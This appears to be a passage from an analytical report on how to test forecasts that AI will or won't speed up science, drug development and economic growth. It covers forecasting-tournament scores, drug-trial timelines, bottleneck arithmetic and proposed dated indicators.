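A common way to score a probability is to square the gap between it and the outcome, counting an event that happens as 1 and one that doesn't as 0. A perfect forecast scores 0, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' probability scores 0.95 and the experts' 0.84, both close to the worst possible score of 1.

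The same groups that underestimated progress in AI overestimated it in hydrogen and carbon capture. A forecaster who raised every estimate of technological progress because of the Olympiad result would have done even worse on those two technologies. Individual forecasters also failed to beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend, partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events.

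Forecasts over shorter periods have been better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for that year were mostly close, although the one for a cybersecurity test was 20 percentage points too low.

### Medicine and economic growth

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked what share of the sales of recently approved US drugs would come from drugs discovered with AI. The median expert expected 1.6 percent in 2027, 5 percent in 2030 and 25 percent in 2040, while the median superforecaster expected 45 percent in 2040.

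A few narrower questions have closed. The answer to Manifold's *Will an AI-designed drug get FDA approval by the end of 2025* was no. Good Judgment Open's *As of 30 September 2025, how many novel drug candidates* (2025) asked how many of Insilico's AI-derived drugs would have entered phase 3 trials registered with the FDA, and the answer was none.

These forecasts depend heavily on definitions. According to BioPharma Boardroom's *CPHI Annual Report predicts AI to transform all processes in drug development*, a survey of 250 drug companies suggested that 52 percent of new drugs approved by 2030 would be "discovered or developed using AI." That is ten times the expert panel's figure for sales, but the survey's definition is broader. A company that used AI only to plan a trial could say that it had developed the drug with AI, while the panel's question covers only drugs discovered with AI methods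 available after 2022.

Even 5 percent by 2030 requires unusual speed. Drugs that succeeded took an average of 10.5 years from phase 1 to approval, according to figures Murphy and colleagues showed the panel. At that pace, a drug that a company started work on in January 2023 and took into phase 1 only 18 months later would win approval around the end of 2034. To contribute to sales in 2030, it would have to get through trials in about six years.

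Forecasts of faster growth, such as Bayesian Investor's forecast of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, will take even longer to resolve. The same post makes a prediction that can be tested sooner, that by about 2030 AI will be more productive than people at jobs such as rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten class. But the prediction covers only "whichever of those tasks are needed for economic growth." If AI still can't run a kindergarten class in 2031, a defender of the forecast could say that growth didn't require it.

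The expert panel's forecast of AI progress is also easy to misread. The survey described a "rapid progress" world in which AI researchers shorten years of research to days, weeks or months, and asked what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that this world had arrived. The average answer was 23 percent. The first reports presented this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress, and the Forecasting Research Institute corrected them after readers of its *Introducing LEAP* objected. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate could still answer 23 if they expected 23 percent of the panel to call it rapid. The question also concerns what AI can do, not how people use it, so in that world AI could design excellent cancer drugs while trials took as long as before.

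Experts have since become somewhat more optimistic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts' average estimate of AI's impact by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, on a scale where 8 means an impact like electricity's. The survey closed in May, before OpenAI and Anthropic announced their solutions.

### What a surprise should change

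In August 2026 Angie Nixon won a Florida primary after the prediction market Kalshi had given her a 5 percent chance. HR NEWS's *Betting on the Ballot* (2026) points out that one such miss proves little, since events with a 5 percent chance should happen one time in 20. If 20 independent events each have a 5 percent chance, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one of them happens. A watchdog group checked whether the market's probabilities were reliable by examining 645 primaries, and found that underdogs in competitive races won about 30 percent more often than the odds implied.

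A single surprise is still evidence. Suppose someone trusts two forecasters equally, and one gives an event a 5 percent chance while the other gives it 50 percent. If the event happens, the second forecaster's view becomes ten times as credible as the first's.

Several surprises may also share one cause. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave probabilities of 2.3, 7.2, 9.3 and 20.1 percent to four AI results, all of which occurred. If the results had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 32,000. But better language models raised the scores on all of them, so the forecasters made one large mistake about AI rather than four separate ones.

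That mistake is relevant only to the part of a medical forecast that depends on AI's ability. Suppose a forecaster sees a 50 percent chance that AI will be good enough to find cures for most cancers by 2030, and a 20 percent chance that, if it is, patients will have those cures by 2035. The chance of both is 10 percent. If the Riemann proof raises the first number to 90 percent, the combined chance rises to 18 percent. Further results in mathematics can't raise it above 20 percent without evidence that trials will get faster.

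There is also reason to expect AI's abilities to grow faster in some fields than in others. Andrew Granville, a number theorist at the University of Montreal, told the Bulgarian broadcaster BNT in *Изкуственият интелект овладя математиката* that mathematics is easy for AI because people can state the goal clearly to a computer. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that the intelligence behind the proof does not extend far beyond fields such as mathematics and coding.

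People can also overreact. After the proof, prices on real-money prediction markets implied a chance of over 50 percent that someone would resolve P versus NP before 2028, up from 5 percent a week earlier. (P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.) Zvi thinks the old price was too low but the jump was too large.

### Six steps for testing a claim

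The following procedure works for claims that AI will transform a field and for claims that it won't.

1. **Name the stage and the baseline.** "AI makes drug discovery faster" could refer to choosing a target, designing a molecule or the whole path to approval. The baseline should be the usual time for that same stage. A comparison with the slowest project on record will flatter any tool.

2. **Find the stage's share of the total time.** If AI makes a stage instantaneous, the whole process becomes 1 ÷ (1 − share) times as fast. ITIF's *Harnessing AI to Accelerate Innovation in the Biopharmaceutical Industry* (2024) puts discovery and preclinical work at five to six years. With another 10.5 years for trials and approval, that is about a third of the total, so eliminating it would make drug development only 1.5 times as fast. Duraisamy, in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, guesses that AI could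 address 90 percent of what limits mathematics but 30 percent of what limits aviation, which gives maximum speed-ups of 10 and 1.4. As he admits, the shares may change once AI passes some threshold.

3. **Classify what remains.** The rest of the time may come from physical processes, missing data, too little capacity or rules, and one delay can have several causes. The answer shows whether money or reform could shorten it.

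4. **Ask whether the limit has moved before, and how fast.** Since extending a trend predicted outcomes in the 2022 tournament about as well as individual experts did, the trend is a sensible starting point. Anyone who expects a sharp break from it should say what will cause the break. The price of sequencing DNA has fallen enormously, for example, while the price of making it has stalled.

5. **State which AI the claim assumes.** A claim about much stronger AI than today's needs a date for that AI's arrival, or its supporters can postpone the test forever.

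6. **Name a dated observation that would count against the claim.** In September 2026 the Moscow mathematician Andrei Sobolevsky guessed that most of the five Millennium problems then remaining would fall within five to ten years, and said that if they hadn't, "we'll laugh" at his forecast in 2036, as RTVI's *Осталось пять «задач тысячелетия»* reports. By contrast, nobody can score the headline of Bloomberg Law's *FDA Approval for AI-Designed Drugs Probably Isn't That Far Away* (2026), because it gives no date.

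### "AI will bring drug trials down to about a year"

Amodei suggested this possibility, but what it means depends on which trials the year covers. The average successful drug spends 2.3 years in phase 1, 3.6 in phase 2, 3.3 in phase 3 and 1.3 waiting for approval.

| What takes one year | Time from phase 1 to approval | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 3 alone | 8.2 years | 1.3x |
| Each of the three phases | 4.3 years | 2.4x |
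| All three phases and the approval | 1 year | 10.5x |

Only the last version would be radical. It would leave mostly recruitment, preparation, follow-up and review. Recruitment depends largely on capacity, while preparation and review depend on both capacity and rules. In follow-up, researchers have to wait for the outcome unless they have data showing that an early marker predicts it.

The limit is tight for rentosertib, whose treatment periods in phase 2a and phase 3 add up to 64 weeks before counting recruitment, analysis and approval. With a reliable 12-week marker in phase 3, the total would be 24 weeks, leaving about half a year for everything else. For a slow disease, the claim therefore depends more on early markers, or on running the phases at the same time, than on better molecules.

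These limits eased for the COVID-19 vaccines, but under unusually favorable conditions. The 12-year effort to get bone density accepted as a marker is a more typical precedent for chronic diseases.

Amodei was talking about much better AI than today's, so a supporter has to say when it will exist. If the answer is 2029, the phase 3 trials for chronic diseases that begin in 2030 would be a fair way to test even the middle version of the claim. If fewer than half have finished by the end of 2032, which allows twice the promised time, the claim is wrong. On present evidence, a one-year phase 3 trial is plausible for a very effective drug whose effects show quickly, but one year from first volunteer to approval is unlikely to become normal for chronic diseases.

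### "AI won't speed up science, because experiments set the pace"

The claim that AI won't speed up science is false as it stands, because science includes mathematics and theoretical physics, where AI already finishes some work far faster than people do. A defensible version would be limited to a field such as biology that uses animals. It would also give a number, since "won't speed up" could mean no gain at all or a gain of less than tenfold.

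Suppose the claim is that AI will make such projects less than twice as fast. In the 36-month project that Hebenstreit and colleagues imagine, laboratory work takes 12 months and cognitive work takes 24. If AI makes the cognitive work four times as fast and doesn't speed up the laboratory work, the project takes 18 months, half the original time. The claim is therefore true of that project only if AI speeds up the cognitive work less than fourfold. Someone who believes that experiments are the bottleneck also has to defend this limit on AI, or show that experiments take up a larger share of the time than in this example.

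Much of what people call experimental time is also not spent waiting for physical processes. Incubation, for example, took only about five days of the six-month protein project by OpenAI and Ginkgo. Animal studies involve more of this waiting, and robots have so far done little to shorten them.

AlphaFold largely replaced the slow work of measuring protein structures, but no AI has yet done the same for mouse studies. The skeptics' evidence comes mostly from the AI of 2025 and 2026, so it supports a forecast for the next few years much better than one for 2040.

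A group of laboratories could test the claim by recording when each animal project starts and finishes. If projects that begin in 2029 take half as long as similar ones that began in 2026, and their results hold up equally well, the claim is wrong. A more defensible version would be that AI will not make animal research ten times faster by 2031.

### Mistakes on both sides

The number of experiments a laboratory runs is a separate measure from the time each one takes. Optimists often treat a large number as proof of speed, but a total such as Lila's 950,000 messenger RNA sequences does not show how long any one test took. Skeptics who point to a three-month experiment may forget that a laboratory can run hundreds of them at once.

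Both sides also choose convenient examples. OpenAI's 372 families of results came from about 4,000 problems, so they do not show what happens to a typical problem. Vertex's disappointment with 50 AI companies does not represent every drugmaker's experience either. Successful predictions need the same caution, because among thousands of stories about AI, a few will contain a correct date by luck. In July 2026, a writer known online as Myk published a story in which the Riemann hypothesis falls on November 21, the day the Lean community certified the proof. The same story has Gödel's theorems, which mathematicians proved long ago, falling in February 2027.

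Skeptics are more prone to treat today's limit as permanent. In June 2025 the Clay institute's president said that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the Millennium problems. OpenAI solved one 15 months later. Optimists make a related mistake when they assume that because one limit was overcome, the next will be overcome just as quickly.

The hardest claims to assess are those that no result could disprove. "AI will find a way" has no deadline, so a supporter can always ask for more time. "There is always another bottleneck" is true of any process with a slowest step, including one that has become a hundred times faster. Adding a number and a date makes both claims testable. For example, an optimist could predict more than 100 new drug approvals a year by 2035, and a skeptic fewer than 70.

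### What to watch

An indicator is useful if the two sides expect different values for it. The number of AI-related papers in the natural sciences is a poor indicator because both sides expect it to keep rising. It rose 26 percent in 2025 to about 80,150, according to Stanford HAI. The first FDA approval of an AI-designed drug will also be weak evidence, since most skeptics expect one eventually. A better indicator is the drug failure rate, which skeptics think could stay around 90 percent, according to Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026).

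The growth figures in the table come from the two cases in Jones and Tonetti's March draft. The other thresholds are proposals, and either side could reasonably choose different ones before the results come in. Reforms unrelated to AI may also shorten the time needed to prepare a first trial.

| Indicator | Latest value | Source | If AI loosens the limits | If the limits hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
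| Average time from phase 1 to approval | 10.5 years | Murphy and colleagues | Under 7 years by 2035 | 9 years or more |
| Share of drugs entering trials that fail | About 90% | Axios | Under 75% for drugs that enter trials in 2028 | 85% or more |
| New drugs the FDA approves each year | About 47 | FDA | Over 100 by 2035 | Under 70 |
| Time from requesting an FDA meeting to applying for a first trial | 380 days | HHS | Under 200 days by 2029 | Over 300 days |
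| Time AI saves a scientist who benefits from it | Just under 7 hours a week | Campus Technology | Over 20 hours by 2029 | Under 12 hours |
| US economic growth | About 2% a year | Jones and Tonetti | Over 6% by 2030 | 2 to 2.5% |
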